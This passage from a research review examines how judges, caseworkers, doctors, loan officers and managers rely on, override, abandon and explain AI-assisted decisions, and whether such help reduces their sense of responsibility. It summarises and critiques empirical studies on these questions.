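Albright's interpretation is that the recommendation made mistakes less costly for the judge. Releasing someone who goes on to commit a crime can damage a judge's reputation, but a judge who followed a recommendation can point to it. The claim has become more cautious over time. A 2024 version of the paper put the effect at 50% and described the recommendations as giving judges reputational cover. The 2025 version lowered the estimate and referred to "reducing their liability", and the abstract now refers more generally to changing the cost of certain decisions. (American judges are generally immune from lawsuits over their rulings, so "liability" here is closer to what a judge might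 have to answer for in public.)

The natural experiment is good evidence that the recommendation mattered separately from the score. It is weaker evidence about judges' motives. They might also follow a recommendation to save effort or because they take it as a sign of what the state wants, and those motives would produce similar numbers.

Judges also differed in how often they followed the recommendations. According to the 2024 version, this widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute also says that judges follow algorithmic recommendations inconsistently across types of defendants. Giving everyone the same recommendation can therefore increase inequality if judges override it more often for one group.

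*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) provides more evidence that overrides depend on what a judge stands to lose. Just before the vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and they returned to normal shortly afterwards. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, even though a court that measured only agreement with the algorithm would have seen an improvement.

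### What child-protection workers knew about their tool

Grimon and Mills (2025) found a more encouraging result in child protection, where workers decide whether to send an investigator to a family that someone has reported. Their field experiment randomly varied whether workers had an algorithm's risk score, and workers made better decisions with the score. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, describes this as one of the few bright spots in the economic research.

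Almog points to how the agency introduced the tool. Managers encouraged workers to consult it in team meetings, and training taught them what they could do better than the algorithm. Workers knew that the algorithm had learned only from the family's background and that only they had the details of the call. So they had a specific reason to depart from the score whenever the call contained something alarming or reassuring. The better judges in Angelova and colleagues' data also used information the algorithm lacked, as does the doctor with the morning's blood test. Having such information seems a more promising reason to override the algorithm than a general feeling that its output is wrong.

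Almog suggests that the managers' encouragement may also have mattered because it reduced the stigma of using the tool. This is based on a separate experiment, in which people used AI less when they expected someone to review how they used it. Grimon and Mills' study can't separate the effects of training, encouragement and the score, since the agency had already provided the training and encouragement when workers got the score.

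Experience may also affect how often workers override. Cheng and Chouldechova, cited by Chen and colleagues, found that less experienced child-welfare workers followed algorithmic risk scores more closely, while senior workers tended to do further screening of their own. This does not show that the extra screening improved their decisions, and most of the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study presumably also thought they had good reasons to override.

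### Using AI less and giving it up

Much of the evidence on people stopping their use of AI comes from asking them what they do or would do. Some doctors, for example, have said they would stop using a system, but their answers don't show whether they did.

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, asked 121 people in the United States and Britain about three AI advisors. The advisors addressed eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to accept a promotion or keep more time for one's children. They differed in whether their recommendations fitted the participant's values and whether their reasons did. When choosing which advisor to ask, people most often (40% of the time) picked the one that reasoned from their values but recommended the opposite choice. So people may consult an AI because it might disagree with them, in which case overriding it doesn't mean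 it failed them.

Participants then imagined using the same three advisors for new tasks. They declined all three 12% of the time when the task was to consult an advisor and 38% of the time when the advisor would act on their behalf. This suggests that people who refuse to let an AI act for them may still want its advice. However, the choices were hypothetical and participants had only just encountered the chatbots, so the results show what people would refuse in advance, not how they react when something goes wrong.

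Two surveys of everyday AI use in Britain don't show whether mistakes lead people to cut back. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found that half of Britons use AI every week despite worries about privacy and trust. Roar News' *The Imminent Burst* reports that almost half of the 2,055 British adults surveyed by King's College London researchers were limiting their AI use. Both can be true, since someone can use a chatbot every day for recipes and never ask it about her health. "Limiting" could also mean anything from checking more carefully to giving up AI for most purposes.

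Usage logs could answer some of these questions, but they need careful interpretation, particularly for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and which users can interrupt partway. A user who interrupts an agent might be overriding it, if she corrects it and lets it continue. She might also be starting to give up on it, or adding something she forgot to mention. To distinguish these cases, researchers would need to see what she did next and whether she gave the agent a similar task the following week. A rising rate of interruptions could be a good sign if it meant that users were watching more closely.

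*Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) linked conversations with an AI assistant on an American investment platform to the users' trades. Comparing investors who adopted the assistant at different times, Baldinger found that adoption shifted investment from individual shares to index funds by 7.6 percentage points. The expected return that investors lost by failing to diversify fell by 0.43 percentage points on average, and by 1.01 points among those with the least diversified portfolios. Investors chose when to start using the assistant, so some may already have been planning to diversify. If the estimates are right, people who stopped using such an assistant after one poor answer could lose a good deal of expected return.

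### When stopping makes sense

Whether a mistake is a good reason to stop depends on what came before it. Suppose the doctor gets 10% of doses wrong when she works alone. She thinks the program is equally likely to be a good one, which is wrong for 5% of patients, or a bad one, which is wrong for 20%. If its very first output is wrong, the probability that it is a bad one is

(0.5 × 0.20) / (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.8

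and she should expect it to be wrong for about 17% of patients. She would do better alone. If the mistake comes after 19 correct outputs, the probability of a bad program is only about 13%. She should then expect it to be wrong for about 7% of patients, fewer than she would get wrong herself. Dropping it at that point would be the kind of aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues described.

This calculation assumes that all mistakes are equally bad and that the doctor either follows every output or ignores the program. But she can also override only the outputs she has reason to doubt. For example, if the program goes wrong mainly when a recent blood test is missing from the record, she can ignore it for those patients and keep using it for the rest. Stopping is easier to justify when she can't see a pattern in the mistakes, when they are dangerous and hard to catch, or when checking the output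 takes longer than doing the work herself.

Whether an investor should stop using AI advice depends partly on what she would use instead. According to King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026), most of the language models in one study recommended more cautious portfolios than professional advisers did, with little reduction in long-term volatility. Over 20 years, following the models could cost an investor as much as £42,000 in lost returns on each £100,000, so she could be right to reject their advice. But the professionals' fees used up much of their advantage, so switching to an adviser might gain her much less than the comparison of portfolios suggests.

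One doctor sees too few cases to judge most programs well. Even with the sepsis program that missed two-thirds of cases, a doctor on one ward could easily have blamed the misses on bad luck. A hospital that collects its doctors' overrides and follows up on what happened to the patients can better judge whether everyone should stop using a program.

A doctor who stops using the program also loses evidence that might change her mind about it. If she keeps consulting it, even while overriding it, she can see whether it improves after an update, and the hospital has a record of both its recommendation and her decision. After she quietly stops using it, she may go on avoiding a program that has become better than she is. A tribunal that later reviews her treatment of a particular patient will have to ask why she stopped using the program, rather than why she ignored its recommendation, because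 she never saw one.

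## How do people explain AI-assisted decisions to others?

A doctor who has used a dosing program may have to tell the patient why she chose a dose, whether or not she followed the program. The decision was hers, so an honest explanation gives her own reasons, such as the morning's blood test, and mentions the program only as far as it influenced her. Explaining is harder for a loan officer whose bank lets an AI system decide on loans. She has no reasons of her own to give a rejected customer, so an honest explanation would have to describe what led the system to reject the application, which she may not know.

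Most research on these conversations uses interviews and observation, which can show what people do and the reasons they give, but not how common each behaviour is.

### What doctors and teachers would want to tell others

Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, asked nine doctors and five teachers what they would do with the information an AI system gave them. The doctors imagined working at a large hospital and using an AI's recommendations to choose drug doses for a patient whom other doctors were also treating. The teachers imagined using an AI to place students in computer science courses at different levels. Each person looked at a mock screen with buttons that did nothing, thought aloud about the decision, and described what they expected the buttons to do. The interviews lasted 72 minutes on average.

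The researchers sorted the answers into 60 kinds of action. Thirteen took place inside the system, such as correcting a patient's data, and 17 outside it, such as phoning a pharmacist. The other 30 were changes in what the person thought or felt, such as comparing the output with what they already knew. These mental actions made up about 82% of the actions people mentioned (2,190 of 2,660). For example, one doctor said that information about the model's variables would make them trust the system more.

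If that is typical, records of clicks miss most of what an explanation does to its reader. The exact figure of 82% is less meaningful, because it depends on how finely the researchers divided what people said. They counted 2,660 actions in 737 quotes, between three and four per quote.

Mansi and colleagues then linked the actions to 12 kinds of information. Two are about how a person's data affect the output, three are about how the model was built, three come under the heading "user accountability", and four are about the user's surroundings, including what colleagues decided. People asked most often for outside references, such as practice guidelines or state teaching standards. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that users need something independent to check an output against.

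| Information | What people wanted to know | Some of the linked actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routes to support | How to report an error or get help, and how soon somebody would respond | Correct the data, consult a colleague, ask for help, stop using the system |
| Consequences for the user | What using the system could mean for the user | Tell others who is responsible for the decision, share a rationale, request more information, stop using the system |
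| Consequences with other stakeholders | How using the system would affect dealings with patients, parents and others | Share a rationale, help someone understand the output, print information, consult a colleague |

People cared about how quickly they could get support. One teacher would lose faith in the system if a correction took a semester, because by then the student would be in the wrong class. One doctor wanted answers to medical questions within 20 minutes. People disagreed about how useful it was to know the consequences they themselves could face. A teacher thought this information would balance her personal worries, while a doctor feared that it would give other users' anecdotes more weight than evidence.

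The third kind is the most relevant to explaining a decision. One doctor wanted to see a drug's price alongside the AI's recommendation, to judge whether the patient could afford to keep taking it. Another wanted information to use when talking to a patient's spouse, children or legal representative. A list of the features that most influenced the recommendation would not have helped either doctor with this.

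The list of actions also separates passing on what the system displayed from sharing one's own decision and reasons. A doctor can show the patient the screen and add nothing, or explain the dose without mentioning that a program recommended one.

These three kinds of information fit the term "accountability" only loosely. Under Bovens's definition, someone must be able to question the user and judge the answer. Consequences for the user come closest to this. Routes to support reverse the roles by letting the user question the people who run the system.

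Two of the nine doctors said they became frustrated by incorrect justifications or other wrong information in the system and decided not to use it. Perhaps they took a bad justification as a sign that the doses were unreliable too. They may also have disliked relying on something they could not repeat to a patient or a colleague. Another doctor did not mind if the system's makers had wrong assumptions about her work, as long as the system gave the right answer and matched her own line of thinking.

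This study had no working system, so nobody in it actually stopped using one. The 14 people said what they would do in an imagined situation, and a doctor who says she would phone the pharmacist may not do so when a full ward is waiting. The researchers also designed the screen, including features such as a way to request an audit, so the list of actions partly reflects the features they chose. They call the work formative, and it is best read as a list of things people may want to do, with little evidence about how often they would do them.

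### Researchers and the sources they must defend

Scientists also have to explain their decisions, because they answer to reviewers and readers for the claims they publish, whichever tools they used. In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, Gautam, Choi and colleagues (2026) watched 15 researchers, 11 of them doctoral students, think aloud as they searched for papers and developed research questions. In sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, the participants used an AI tool of their choice, then Research Rabbit, which maps the links between papers, and Elicit, which summarises papers with a language model.

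Seven of the 15 complained that the tools used the same confident tone whether or not a question had a clear answer, so they couldn't tell from the tone what to check. Nine did not know where the material came from or how the tool had selected it. One of them, who worked in library science, considered the tool unsuitable for some studies because researchers can't report their sources with certainty if they don't know which databases it searched. Without that information, a researcher also can't explain to a reviewer how she found her papers.

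Participants mostly responded by limiting what they used AI for. Ten used it only for organising papers and other supporting tasks, and nine insisted on making the important scholarly judgements themselves. Eight checked names, years and citations by hand, often more than once. One recalled giving up AI tools after getting confident but irrelevant answers too many times.

All 15 also judged papers by signs such as a familiar author, the number of citations or the journal. These checks are quick and often sensible, but while they can suggest that a paper is sound, they give little evidence that it supports the claim the AI attached to it. One participant had come across a citation that was probably real but had no connection to the topic.

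Gautam and colleagues write that participants consistently checked each AI output, but they counted only eight people checking by hand, which doesn't support such a strong claim. Some of the others may have checked without saying so. Thinking aloud in front of an observer may have made everyone more careful. The sessions ended before any reviewer could ask a question, so the study shows how people prepare to defend their work but not how they defend it.

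### Loan officers who could not overrule the AI

In *‘Let Me Explain’*, Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić (2025) watched people give reasons to others, comparing a German bank, a plant-breeding company, and the recruitment department of a consumer goods company. In each, an AI system had taken over a decision that experts used to make. The experts could not easily overrule the system but still had to present its decisions to the people who depended on them. Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026) summarizes the research for managers.

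At the bank, Mayer observed the work for about 31 days between 2019 and 2025 and spoke to 55 loan officers and 15 customers. Until 2017, the officers had considerable discretion. They could, for example, approve a borderline application at a higher interest rate, and they explained a rejection by pointing to something the customer would recognise, such as existing debts. Then the bank's management gave the decision to a predictive AI system. Officers now entered the customer's data, and the system approved or rejected the loan. Each rejection came with a page of bullet points meant to help the officer understand and explain the decision.

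The page often did not help. One officer described a customer with an above-average income and no debts, whom the system had rejected for an "unstable financial situation". He had no idea what that meant.

Many officers responded by not showing customers the page. Instead, they used their own knowledge of banking to give reasons, such as a weak credit history or an income threshold that had risen with inflation, even when these were not the reasons on the page. Mayer and colleagues call this masking. One officer found inflation a convenient reason because the customer had no way of knowing otherwise.

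Customers sometimes had reason to doubt an officer's explanation. In one meeting that Mayer observed, an officer blamed a problematic credit history, but the customer said he had no outstanding debts. The officer insisted that there must be a negative entry the customer didn't know about. The customer thought this was weird but let it go. According to Harvard Business Review, several customers noticed that officers became confused when asked follow-up questions, and some took their business to another bank.

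The officers' main motive seems to have been fear for their jobs. Customers who realised that the officer only typed in their data might decide to do it themselves online. The officers' pride was also at stake. Strich, Mayer and Fiedler had earlier studied how employees' sense of who they were at work changed when their company gave them an AI system they could not influence or overrule. The University of Passau's description of that research quotes a former bank chief executive, who said that loan consultants had defined themselves by being able to decide on a million euros alone. The system made experienced consultants feel devalued.

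Masking may also have been bad for the bank. By 2025, a manager there was worried that customers would see no value in a bank with branches and personal advice. It's hard to say how much the explanations contributed to this, because customers turned down by one bank have an obvious reason to try another. The study also didn't compare masking with having officers show customers the page. Xu and Qi, in *Do Customers Exhibit Algorithm Aversion in Bank Loan Approvals?*, found that customers prefer human loan officers but accept an algorithm more readily when they can understand how it decides. The page as it stood would not have helped them understand much.

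Masking left the wrong person answering the questions, because management, not the loan officer, had chosen the system, the data and the rule against overriding it. A customer who believes that an officer rejected her because of inflation has no reason to ask management about an AI system, and she is unlikely to discover any mistake the system made.

### Seed sorters and recruiters

The seed sorters at the plant company started out the same way as the loan officers. For decades, they had judged seeds by looking at them and rubbing them in their hands. The new machines took x-ray and other images of each seed and sorted it immediately, so nobody could reverse a decision. The sorters still had to explain the results to supply chain managers, who decided which batch went to which buyer. When a batch did badly, a sorter would look at the rejected seeds, find a visible defect and give that as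 the reason, even if the model had based its decision on something else.

Supply chain managers found this useless because they couldn't plan shipments around "colour". They worked with the same sorters all the time, so they told them. The sorters began to study the machines' images and graphs, and noticed patterns they had never used before, such as uneven chlorophyll, which could mean that some seeds would sprout late. They ran small research projects to compare the images with what happened in the field, and eventually met the managers every week to go through batches. Mayer and colleagues call this practice "enhancing", because the sorters added knowledge that the system's report did not contain.

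This is the most encouraging of the three cases, but a manager's satisfaction with an explanation is weak evidence that it is accurate. The sorters were explaining the seeds at least as much as the model. A pattern in the image can predict late sprouting even if the model rejected the batch for another reason, and a manager deciding where to send the batch mainly needs to know about the seeds. Managers also used these explanations to answer complaints and sometimes refuse refunds, and if I were a buyer, I would be more careful about that use.

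 The company had money at stake in those conversations, and nobody independent checked what the buyer heard.

Senior managers had always had a low opinion of the recruiters' judgement and complained that the recruiters wasted their time with poor candidates. In 2018, the company introduced an AI tool that selected candidates by matching their personality traits with patterns in employees' performance. Recruiters no longer saw applicants' CVs or letters, but they welcomed the tool because it gave them numbers. They presented its scores and word clouds to the managers as objective facts. Mayer and colleagues call this showcasing, the opposite of masking.

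The AI's outputs impressed managers until they tried to use the numbers. One manager asked a recruiter whether a personality score of 59 was good or bad. The recruiter said it was low, and the manager asked why. The recruiters had no good answer because they didn't understand the outputs well either.

So they spent four months with the tool's developers designing a new report. It compared each candidate with high- and low-performing employees, described each score in words and suggested interview questions about weak traits. Managers liked it and used it. One manager who was torn over a candidate cited her score of over 1,000 as part of his case for hiring her.

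The new report was easier to read, but the recruiters presented it as the work of the tool alone, although they had chosen the comparison groups and written the descriptions themselves. A manager who thought the comparison unfair would not have known that a recruiter had made it. Mayer and colleagues call this practice calibrating. It hides the human part in a decision, while masking hides the AI's part, and both make it harder to find the person who could answer a question.

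Mayer and colleagues trace the differences to two conditions. Loan officers and seed sorters had expertise that their clients respected, so they saw the AI as a threat and hid it, while recruiters saw it as support. Seed sorters and recruiters dealt with the same people repeatedly, so they learned that their explanations were failing. Loan officers had less chance to learn this, because a customer might come in only once in several years and those who were unconvinced left.

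That is plausible, but three cases can't establish it. The researchers collected their data separately and noticed the common theme afterwards, and the workplaces differ in many other ways. One difference that seems especially important is that the sorters could find out whether their reasons held up, because the seeds grew. Nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released, or whether a rejected customer would have repaid the loan. Meeting customers more often would not have given the loan officers that information.

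Only the bank's loan officers explained decisions to the people they affected. The recruiters gave their explanations to managers, and the candidates the tool had filtered out were not present.

### Where a reason gets lost

The reason for a loan decision can be lost or changed at three points before it reaches the customer: when the system turns its calculation into a displayed explanation, when the loan officer interprets that explanation, and when the officer gives the customer a rationale. The following example traces one rejection through these steps. The customer is invented, but the loan officer behaves like those at the German bank.

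She has a good income and no debts. The model, trained on the records of past customers, rates her as a risk mainly because her monthly spending varies a lot. That rating may be wrong, since the variation could have a harmless cause, such as a few large bills for a parent's care.

The system then displays its explanation as bullet points, which only approximate the model's rules. Her explanation reads "unstable financial situation". This leaves out which figures were unstable and how much they mattered, though it isn't exactly false. In other cases, an approximation could name a factor that hardly affected the result.

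Next, the officer has to understand the phrase on the page, but he can't connect it with the good income and lack of debts he sees. He may suspect a mistake. Yet he would probably have immediately understood the factor the model actually used. One of the loan officers told Mayer that when they decided for themselves, they were suspicious of customers whose monthly expenses varied a lot. The model used the same factor, but the wording of one bullet point kept the officer from recognizing it.

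Finally, to avoid looking uninformed, he tells the customer she was rejected because the income threshold has gone up with inflation. She waits for a pay rise and applies again with the same spending pattern, and the system rejects her again. She never mentions her parent's bills, because nobody has told her that her spending was the problem.

Each step can fail in its own way, and each needs a different test.

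| Step | In this case | What can go wrong | A way to test it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computation | Varied spending counts against her | The data are wrong, or the pattern doesn't apply to her | Check the data, and compare predictions with repayments where the bank did lend |
| Displayed explanation | "Unstable financial situation" | It is vague, or names something that hardly mattered | Change the factor it names and run the application again |
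| User's understanding | "This must be a mistake" | The officer misreads it, or reads too much into it | Ask him to predict the system's decision on a similar customer |
| Rationale | A higher income threshold | The officer omits, softens or invents a reason | Compare what he said with what was on the page |

It matters which step fails, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the main reason survives each of the three handovers 90% of the time, independently of the others. The customer then hears it in about 73% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and a perfect display would raise this to 81%. But if the officer gives a stock reason four times out of five, the customer hears the real one in only about 16% of cases, and a perfect display would raise this to 18%. Developers who work only on the display could spend a lot of effort on an explanation that rarely reaches the customer.

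But the steps are not really independent. An officer who reads "monthly spending varied by more than half" has something to tell the customer and less need to make up a reason. So a more specific display might also help with the rationale, unless he is hiding the page mainly to protect his job.

A subtle misunderstanding at the third step is to treat an explanation of one decision as a general rule. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes interviews in which people studied three explanations of an AI's score for one applicant and later had to predict a second applicant's score from those explanations alone. This tested whether they realised that the explanations applied only to the first applicant. A loan officer could easily make this mistake. If one customer's page attributes the result to an overdraft, he may conclude that the system always treats overdrafts as serious, and say so to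 the next customer, whose overdraft made no difference.

Fok and Weld's preference for checkable explanations over faithful ones makes sense for a doctor who can still choose the dose, but not for a customer whose application was rejected. She can't change the decision, and she needs to know what really drove it to work out what to correct, contest or do differently before she applies again. An accurate explanation wouldn't make the decision a good one, but it would give her a true basis for contesting it.

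### Whether the recipient understands

Even an accurate explanation doesn't help someone who can't understand it. There seem to be few experiments on how well people understand AI explanations that are passed on to them by someone else. The closest is probably *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), in which a language model passed on the explanations. Participants looked at charts that explained an AI's decisions, sometimes with text from the language model explaining the charts.

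With the text, people rated their understanding of the AI's decisions about 0.35 points higher and their trust in the AI about 0.26 points higher, which are modest increases. The median rating was 4 with and without the text, but the middle half of the ratings rose from between 3 and 4 to between 4 and 5.

Both results are about how people felt. The text could have raised these ratings simply by being fluent. At MIT Solve, written rationales made recommendations more persuasive without improving the screeners' decisions. The go-between was also a language model with no job to protect, so the experiment can't show what happens when the go-between has a reason to hide something. Mayer and colleagues expect generative AI to change these conversations. It could help experts tailor explanations to each customer, or let customers get explanations without an expert.

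*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* measured how far a savings bank's customers followed the investment advice that the researchers passed on to them. This doesn't show whether the customers understood the advice, since people can follow advice without understanding it.

A direct test would need two groups of people. The first would see an AI's decision with its explanation and explain it to the second in their own words. The researchers would then ask the second group what would have changed the decision, and run the model to check their answers. Asking only whether people were satisfied would miss the kind of failure Mayer found at the bank. One customer there accepted the officer's reasons by saying "I guess you know best", and he might well have reported being satisfied on a questionnaire.

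## Do people feel less responsible when AI helps them decide?

A loan officer at the German bank could have truthfully told a rejected customer that the system made the decision and he only typed in the data. A doctor who accepts a recommended dose can't say that, because she was free to prescribe another. But she may still feel that the decision was only partly hers, and researchers disagree about whether that feeling is mistaken.

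Diffusion of responsibility occurs when people feel less responsible for a task because they share it with others. Kupfer and colleagues suggest it as a possible cause of automation bias, since people may unconsciously leave part of a task to a system as they would to a co-worker. If so, a doctor using such a system would check a dose less carefully because it feels as if somebody has already checked it.

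The rival view is that she may be right. If the program is wrong for one patient in 1,000 and she would be wrong for one in ten on her own, she adds very little. A strong sense of responsibility could even do harm by making her override the program too often.

Under both views, people should feel less responsible when a good system helps them. If the cause is diffusion of responsibility, they should also feel less responsible when they share the task with a poor system. Under the rival view, they should feel less responsible only to the extent that they contribute less.

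Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019) compared sharing a decision with a person and sharing it with a machine. They used a version of the dictator game, in which people decide how to split money with someone who has no say. Participants felt about as responsible and guilty with a machine as with a person. This could mean that responsibility spreads to machines as easily as it does to people, or that it spreads to neither. Telling which is true requires a comparison with people who decide alone.

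### A good alarm and a poor one

Douer and Meyer (2022), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, tested how accurately people judge their contribution. They put 60 engineering students in Tel Aviv into pairs. One student in each pair, the actor, sorted items from an imaginary factory into intact and defective ones. Each item appeared as a rectangle. Defective items tended to be taller, but the heights overlapped so much that nobody could sort them well by eye. An alarm showed red for items it classified as defective and green for the rest. The other student, the observer, sat behind the actor and watched.

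Each pair did 100 items with a weak alarm and 100 with a strong one. The weak alarm was right 69% of the time, which made it about as good as the actor, and the strong alarm was right 87% of the time. After each set, both students answered much the same questions about the actor's contribution as in Douer and Meyer's 2019 study. Their answers gave a rating of the actor's responsibility from 1 to 7. The researchers compared this rating with the share of responsibility an ideal user would have under their entropy formula, and with the share they calculated from what the actor did.

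| Actor's share | Weak alarm | Strong alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calculated for an ideal user | 69% | 12% |
| Calculated from actual behaviour | 81% | 49% |
| Actors' own rating (1–7) | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Observers' rating (1–7) | 4.2 | 3.1 |

Actors and observers both recognized that the actor contributed less with the strong alarm, but observers rated the difference as smaller, although they had watched every item, light and choice. Outsiders' views can differ even more from the user's. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports that pairing an employee with AI can make people hold the employee more responsible. The ratings and percentages are on different scales, so we can't tell from the table whether an actor's rating of 2.5 was too low.

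With the strong alarm, actors said they contributed little, yet they interfered far more than they should have. Judging by their average response rates, they sorted about 81% of items correctly, but they could have sorted 87% correctly by following the alarm every time. They therefore felt little responsibility and also relied on the alarm too little. Douer and Meyer suggest that people who feel superfluous may interfere to be more involved. Actors also seem to have overrated themselves, since they rated their own ability above the weak alarm's when the two were equal.

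### Taking the choice away

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) varied how much people could contribute to decisions by limiting their options. They had 274 people oversee a delivery drone in ten critical situations, such as bad weather. Participants had up to seven seconds to pick one of six responses or reject them all. An AI greyed out responses it classed as unsafe, so some participants could choose from all six, and others from only four, two or one. In the last situation every response led to a crash, so that everyone had experienced at least one crash before rating their responsibility.

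People with a single option felt less responsible than everyone else. They also felt that they knew less about the situation and had done less to cause the crash. Whether people had two, four or six options made no detectable difference.

This fits the rival view fairly well. Someone who can only press one button contributes almost nothing, and the single-option group rejected the AI's choice, its only alternative, in just 22 of about 700 decisions. If people simply felt less responsible as the AI did more of the work, their sense of responsibility should also have fallen between six options and two, but it didn't.

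The single-option group felt less responsible, but it was also the only group that made better decisions and so improved safety. A designer might try to improve safety while keeping people feeling responsible by adding a second, useless option. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices, which could leave a person feeling responsible for a crash they had no real chance to prevent. The study can't show whether people who feel less responsible follow more wrong advice, because the AI always left the right response available until the final crash.

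### Calling the AI an employee

A company can also relabel an AI system without changing what it does. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, May 2026) reports on a study of more than 1,200 managers. When an AI was described as an employee, managers found 18% fewer errors in its work, and they attributed 9 percentage points less of the accountability to individuals and 8 points more to the AI. The study came from Emma Wiles of Boston University and the research institute of Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which advises companies on adopting AI.

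The research paper is much more cautious than that summary. The March 2026 draft of *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Of these, 857 went on to do the experiment and 813 passed an attention check. The managers had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors, either job descriptions or budgets. The researchers told one group that an AI tool had helped draft the documents, another that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had written them, and a third that a human employee called Alex had written them. Afterwards, managers divided 100 points of accountability among themselves, their team, their leaders and the AI.

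Across all 813 managers, calling the AI an employee instead of a tool had no significant effect on any of the main outcomes. The effects in the summary appeared only among the 23% of managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their organisation charts.

| Effect of "AI employee" compared with "AI tool", in points out of 100 | All managers | AI not on the chart | AI on the chart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
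| Accuracy of the review | −0.4 | +1.5 | −6.9 |
| Share asking for another review | +2.6 | −3.1 | +22.1 |
| Accountability given to oneself | −1.7 | +0.5 | −9.3 |
| Accountability given to the AI | +3.2 | +1.7 | +8.4 |

The accuracy score combines how many errors a manager caught with how many of her flags were correct. It averaged 44 for the AI tool in companies with AI on the chart, so a 7-point drop is about 16%, close to the 18% in the summary.

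Wiles and colleagues had reason to expect the effect in these companies, because an "AI employee" is a real category there but may sound like a gimmick elsewhere. They also checked whether company size, industry or managers' use of AI could explain the pattern, but none reproduced it. However, if 23% of those who finished the experiment were in this group, it had only about 190 people, or just over 60 per description. With a group that small, I would want to see the result repeated before reorganising a company around it.

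The descriptions differed in more than the label. Finance managers in the tool group read that they had drafted the documents themselves, with a tool they had recently started using. Those in the AI employee group read that ALEX-3, which had been on their team for six months, had drafted them. Managers could reasonably check a new tool more closely and accept more responsibility for documents they had drafted. Familiarity alone probably doesn't explain the errors, since the human Alex had also been on the team for six months and managers reviewed Alex's documents about as accurately as the tool's.

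According to *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026), Kropp interpreted the requests for another review as "passing the buck". That may be too harsh, because the experiment rewarded managers who requested another review after catching fewer than half of the errors and penalised those who requested one after catching most of them. A manager who suspected she had reviewed the documents badly was therefore right to ask for another review.

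The shift towards the AI is harder to defend. In companies with AI on the organizational chart, managers gave the AI about 19 points when it was a tool and about 27 when it was an employee. An AI system can't be accountable in Bovens's sense, so nobody would answer for those points.

### People who prefer others to decide

Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025) asked in *Passing the Buck to AI* whether people who habitually leave decisions to others also rely more on AI. They measured this habit, which they called "buckpassing", on a scale from 0 to 12, with statements such as "I prefer that people who are better informed decide for me". They also measured vigilance, the habit of gathering and weighing information before deciding.

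The 810 online volunteers in the study judged whether ten statements about nutrition were facts or myths. For each statement, they could answer immediately or first look at ChatGPT's answer, and then at its explanation too. The researchers had prepared ChatGPT's answers in advance so that four of the ten were wrong.

People who scored high on buckpassing looked at the AI's answer 33% of the time, compared with 25% for people who scored low. More of them also said they had relied on the AI most or all of the time (20% against 12%). They spent about 0.4 seconds less on its explanations for each point on the buckpassing scale, so even a six-point difference would shorten the average of 14 seconds by only two or three seconds. More vigilant people spent slightly longer on the explanations.

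These effects are small. Buckpassing, vigilance and rushed, anxious decision-making together accounted for less than 1% of the variation in whether people looked at the AI's answer. The link with buckpassing was no longer quite significant (p = 0.06) once the researchers controlled for age, education, knowledge of nutrition and opinion of AI.

The experiment doesn't establish that buckpassers overrely on AI. When the AI was wrong, people who had looked at its answer were right 23% of the time, compared with 57% of the time for those who hadn't. Some of that gap must be because people look when they are unsure. Among those who saw a wrong answer, buckpassers did slightly worse than others, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

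People who leave decisions to others, or "buckpassers", may still feel responsible for them. Mei and colleagues point out that buckpassers tend to find decisions stressful and have little confidence in the ones they make. Such a person might turn to the AI because she feels too responsible, and telling her that the decision is hers alone could make her want its help even more.

### Deciding in groups

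If responsibility spreads across people and machines, someone who works with both colleagues and an AI should feel the least responsible. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked 326 people to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years, with help from COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used for this purpose. Of the participants, 93 worked alone, and the rest worked in 92 groups of two or three that had to agree on each prediction in a chatroom.

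Groups followed the program more often than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong. They accepted 76% of its right predictions and 68% of its wrong ones, while individuals accepted 63% and 53%. As a result, groups were not significantly more accurate overall (58% against 55%). Adding a second person also failed to reduce errors in Skitka's flight simulator.

Participants then learned what each defendant had done. They used a pie chart to divide the credit for each correct prediction, or the responsibility for each wrong one, between themselves, the AI and any teammates. Chiang and colleagues compared these shares with an equal split, which would be a half for someone working alone and a third for someone in a group. By that standard, group members took less credit for correct predictions than individuals did, and gave the AI more. For wrong predictions, groups and individuals didn't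 differ significantly in how they divided responsibility, even though groups had followed more of the AI's wrong advice.

Someone working alone took about 55% of the credit for a correct prediction, while a group member took about 34%. This gap may overstate how much responsibility was diffused, because the slices of a pie chart have to add up to 100%, so adding a teammate almost automatically shrinks everyone else's slice. A group member could feel just as responsible as someone working alone and still draw a smaller slice. Separate ratings for each party would avoid this problem.

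Groups may also have relied on the program more for a simpler reason, to settle disagreements. The chat logs show that some groups used it as a tiebreaker, and one participant whose group couldn't agree proposed to "just go with the machine". People can do that without feeling any less responsible for the result.

### Does feeling less responsible cause overreliance?

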